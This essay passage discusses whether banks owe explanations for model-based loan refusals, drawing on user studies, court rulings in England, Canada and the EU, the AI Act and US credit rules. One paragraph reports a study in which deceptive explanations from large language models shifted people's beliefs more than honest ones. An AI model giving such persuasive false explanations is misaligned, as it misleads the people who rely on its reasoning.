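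The study did not vary whether the AI system explained itself, so it cannot show that explanations cause this shift. But it suggests that telling people not to blame the machine is not enough to direct their attention to the company behind it. The bank should also tell Samuel who chose the model and who can review his refusal, so that he can question them and not only himself.

### Why satisfaction cannot measure a good answer

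*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows how a bank could go wrong if it judged its explanations simply by asking customers whether they were any good. In the study, 189 people chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pension. After each practice question, one group got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group got an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group saw only the correct age.

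Everyone then took a test without explanations. People who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those who had received empty ones and 2.9 for those who had received none. But the first two groups were equally satisfied with the AI system that had advised them.

The group given empty explanations was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group given none, so the experiment does not show that people prefer an empty explanation to silence. It does show that satisfaction with the adviser did not reveal which explanations had taught people anything. People who did well on the test tended to be happier with the practice session, whatever they had been told. A bank might similarly find that customers who got their loans praise its explanations and those it refused complain about them, even if all the explanations are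 equally good.

False explanations can be more dangerous than empty ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated whether statements were true, read an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they misled people about news headlines more than a false verdict without an explanation did. People found explanations less credible when the logic was faulty, but that gives Samuel little protection, because "your income is too low for the repayments" is logical even if the bank refused him because of his postcode.

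A true answer can also be deeply unsatisfying. If a bank officer admits that he refused an applicant without opening her file because he wanted to go to lunch, she will probably be furious, but she now has grounds to demand a proper decision. A polite letter with an invented reason might have satisfied her, so a bank that judged its answers by how satisfied applicants were would have a reason to send the letter.

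Surveys are also limited because what people want can differ from what others owe them. The man behind the applicant in the queue may badly want to know why the bank refused her, but that does not entitle him to be told. And if most citizens would give up explanations for more accurate decisions, that does not mean she has given up her own claim to one. She may not ask for an explanation if she has never received a useful one or does not know that a model scored her.

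Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation partly because it helps people look after themselves, so evidence about which explanations people can use matters to the moral argument. The bank could test its usual letters by giving them to volunteers along with practice files, some of which list a debt the borrower has already repaid. It could then count how many volunteers find the mistake and know how to challenge it.

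## Whether the law accepts that a system cannot be explained as an excuse

Many lenders and public officials have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not those reasons help anyone. Judges and regulators have therefore had to decide whether decision makers who cannot explain a decision have broken the law, or are excused because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. They have mostly refused to excuse them, but they disagree about how much decision makers have to explain.

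### Why courts make officials give reasons

The Home Secretary used to decide how many years a murderer sentenced to life in England had to serve as punishment. The judges recommended a period, but the Home Secretary could choose a different one, and the prisoner learned little more than the date of his first review. In *Doody* (1993), Lord Mustill complained that prisoners had been hearing from a "distant oracle". The House of Lords, then the highest English court, ruled that the Home Secretary had to tell the prisoner what the judges had recommended and explain any departure from it.

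The ruling rested partly on fairness to a man with years of his life at stake. The prisoner also had a right to challenge an unlawful decision in court, and without reasons he had almost no way of telling whether the decision was unlawful. The loan applicant has the same right and, without reasons, the same difficulty in using it.

English law still has no general rule that officials must give reasons. Parliament often requires them, and where it doesn't, judges ask whether fairness requires them. The reasons can be short, but under *South Bucks v Porter*, a planning case from 2004, they must let the reader understand why the official decided as he did and what he concluded on the main points in dispute. They should also be the real reasons. In *Ermakov* (1995), a council gave a homeless man one reason for rejecting his claim, and its officer gave the court a different one. The Court of Appeal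 did not allow the council to rely on the new reason to defend the decision.

Canada's Supreme Court demanded more in *Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. An official cancelled his citizenship under an exception for the children of foreign governments' diplomats and employees. She relied on an analyst's report for her reasons. The Court found that the report did not address strong arguments that the exception covers only people with diplomatic privileges, and Vavilov kept his citizenship.

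The Court held that when officials have to give reasons, the reasons they give to the person affected must justify the decision. It is not enough that somebody could justify the outcome, and judges may not supplement or replace the official's reasons with better ones of their own. The more a decision can hurt someone, the more the reasons have to show that the official took this into account. If the reasons fall short, judges normally make the official decide again.

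Courts can still uphold a decision that was given without reasons. In Canada, if the official had no duty to give reasons, judges check the record to see whether the decision was reasonable. English judges may infer that an official who gave no reasons had no good reason, but only when the other known facts point overwhelmingly to a different decision.

These cases concern public power, so they do not bind an ordinary bank. But suppose a city council uses the bank's model to hand out emergency loans, and its officials must give reasons. "The score was too high" would probably fail in both countries, because it does not explain why the applicant's debt outweighed her steady job, which is the main point in dispute. The council's official could adopt someone else's reasoning, as the Canadian official adopted an analyst's, but a score contains no argument to adopt. The analyst had written one,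 which judges could read and find inadequate.

The council could show that four in ten past borrowers with such scores failed to repay. Under Canadian law, that might make the refusal justifiable, but it would not show that anyone had justified it to the applicant. If the judges then ordered a new decision, running the model again would not help much, and somebody would have to read her file.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

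European data protection law also covers private companies. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK's credit as too poor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide it.

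Another court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the company should hand over. The Swiss banking law site CDBF reports that the court's list included the data behind each factor and the mathematical formula for the score. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, for guidance, and that court ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

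The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in terms the person can follow. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because few people could understand their own case from either. The explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

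The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Samuel was given this kind of explanation about his income, but it could leave out his postcode. If he ever finds out about such an omission, he can object to it by citing the word "actually" in the ruling.

The Court held that a company must explain the operations however complex they are. Trade secrets are not a complete defence either. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not dictate in advance that trade secrecy always takes priority.

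This is a sensible way to deal with secrecy, because someone outside the company sees the material. It helps less when the system itself is a black box, because a judge could read every weight in a neural network and still be unable to tell the customer anything useful.

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused CK. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court had held that a score can itself be an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. Without this ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it only supplied the score, and the operator that it only followed it.

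In the loan case, the bank refuses everyone above the cutoff, so the score is very likely a decision in this sense. Whoever calculates the score, whether the bank or an outside firm, owes the applicant an explanation. The officer would not personally be in breach for saying "I don't know", but the company responsible for the score would be if it had nothing better to tell her. Her claim would be weaker if the officer studied each file and often overruled the model.

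### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person plays a larger part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected thinks have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the text, which entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the trade body Leaseurope, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

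The bank could describe the system's role without understanding the model, by saying that the model produced a score and the officer compared it with a cutoff. It is less clear whether the "main elements" of the decision include whatever made the score high. They should, because when the score determines the decision, there is hardly anything else to explain. But the wording lets the bank argue otherwise, and on that reading Article 86 would require much less than the Court of Justice did.

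It is also not obvious when she can start using this right. Before the Act changed, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed many rules for high-risk systems, and those for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. Article 86 therefore seems to have applied since August 2026.

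Two other provisions may leave it with little effect. The rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act, so a bank could argue that its model is not yet a high-risk system in law. For a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to the organisation using it only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt a bank that installed its model in 2026 and left it unchanged. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) For now, the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

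### "The score was too high" in American law

In the United States, the bank could not lawfully give the officer's first reply as its reason. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to make lenders give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, contains the detailed rules. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires specific reasons, including the principal ones, and lists telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score as "insufficient". The lender usually has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify her of its decision, and must either include the reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

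The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to name the factors it actually scored and not to leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. If an officer decides without a model, the reasons must come from what he actually reviewed. If the score is inconclusive and he refuses the loan on his own judgement, the reasons must come from both the score and his review.

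The commentary is much less strict about how detailed the explanation must be. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that she had not lived at her address long enough. The bank could tell the applicant that her debts counted against her without explaining why they outweighed her job.

Lenders also have some choice about how to identify the principal reasons. The commentary describes two methods for systems that award points for each factor, in which a higher total is better. A lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. These figures, invented for illustration, show how the methods can disagree:

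| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 25 | 55 |

Debts come first if the bank compares her with people who just passed, because she is 20 points short on debts and only 5 short on residence. Residence comes first if the bank compares her with everyone, because she is then 25 points short on debts and 35 short on residence. With only two factors, the bank would probably list both. With thirty factors, and doubts in the commentary about the value of listing more than four reasons, the choice of method could determine whether she is told about her debts at all.

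A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to find the reasons for a decision, such as Shapley values. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that such methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

The circular states that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence, and that the law does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if that means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The law firm Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review* reports, however, that CFPB examiners found car lenders that had not validated whether their processes for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

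### Whether the American guidance still stands

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, including *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), which dealt with lenders that use AI and pick their reasons from a standard checklist. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

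The National Consumer Law Center states in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the withdrawal notice does not question the content of any of the documents. This is slightly too strong, because the notice says that much of the guidance went beyond the law and criticises a 2023 opinion on bank fees as an example. However, it does not specifically criticise the circular on complex algorithms.

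In 2026, the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both circulars as withdrawn. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a new circular to the same effect in May 2026, but the CFPB's *Recent updates* lists no such document, so lenders should not rely on it.

The circular only interpreted the law, which still requires lenders to give specific, accurate reasons. Regulation B makes no exception for models that are hard to understand. But the bureau no longer tells lenders outright not to use a model they cannot explain, and it is less likely to act against a lender that uses one. States and other federal regulators can still act.

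A rule the bureau published in April 2026 may matter more to the applicant. It removes liability under Regulation B for practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new commentary, under which a neutral factor that stands in for race is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people. The changes it lists do not affect the duty to give reasons. So the bank might have to tell the applicant truthfully that her address counted against her, but she might have no claim under this Act because nobody meant the address to stand in for her race.

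### A duty that begins before the decision

Lawyers get around the principle that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible by pointing to an earlier choice. A bank may be unable to explain today's score, but it could have chosen a different model last year, and the law holds it responsible for that choice. This is the moral argument that people can be at fault for making themselves unable to answer, except that in the legal version a statute or a court has already established the earlier duty.

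Only the American circular explicitly told organisations, in this case lenders, not to use systems they could not explain. The Court of Justice did not ban any model, but a company that cannot explain its scores will break the law whenever a customer asks about one. If enough customers ask, this comes close to a ban. A public body can keep using an opaque model until somebody challenges a decision, and that decision may then be overturned without the body having to give up the model. Article 86 is the weakest support for the pattern, because an organisation might comply by describing the system's role.

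The duty also does not always fall on whoever an outsider would say made the decision. An American lender owes the reasons even if another firm built its model, whereas in Austria the duty fell on the firm that calculated the score. These rules place the duty on an organisation rather than on the loan officer personally, and they usually make clear to the applicant which organisation it is. This is a practical solution to Kiener's worry that victims have too many people to ask, because the applicant can write to the bank without first working out how much each engineer contributed.

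The drawback of this solution is that, under American law, a bank cannot justify using an opaque model by showing that it is more accurate than any model the bank can explain. Congress may have struck the right balance between accuracy and explanation for loans, but it does not follow that a hospital should give up an opaque tool that finds more tumours.

### How far legal rules are evidence about morality

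Kiener recommends learning about moral responsibility from the law, which is also good evidence of what is practical. American lenders have had to give reasons for about half a century and have kept lending, so it is hard to argue that a duty to give specific reasons is too demanding for a bank. However, the examiners' findings show that lenders don't always give accurate reasons, even when required to.

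The law is a poorer guide to what the bank owes the applicant herself. According to the withdrawn circular, the American notices discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain a refusal, and help borrowers improve their prospects or correct a mistake. Congress also hoped the notices would increase competition between lenders. The purpose of helping borrowers is close to Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation. The other purposes would justify requiring banks to send the notices even if no applicant had a personal claim to one.

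Legal duties also change for reasons unrelated to the person affected by a decision. The CFPB withdrew its guidance mainly to spare companies the cost of compliance. That does not show that American banks morally owed their customers less on 13 May 2025 than on 11 May. Courts may also decline to enforce a moral duty because enforcing it would be slow, expensive or open to abuse. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but an official who refuses to explain a decision may still have behaved badly.

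The rules also differ between jurisdictions. An American lender may give "length of residence" as its full explanation, while a company in Austria has to explain the procedure and principles it applied. Two women with identical files, refused on the basis of the same model, could therefore receive very different explanations in Chicago and Vienna. If what a bank morally owes them does not depend on where they live, at least one of these rules does not match that moral obligation.
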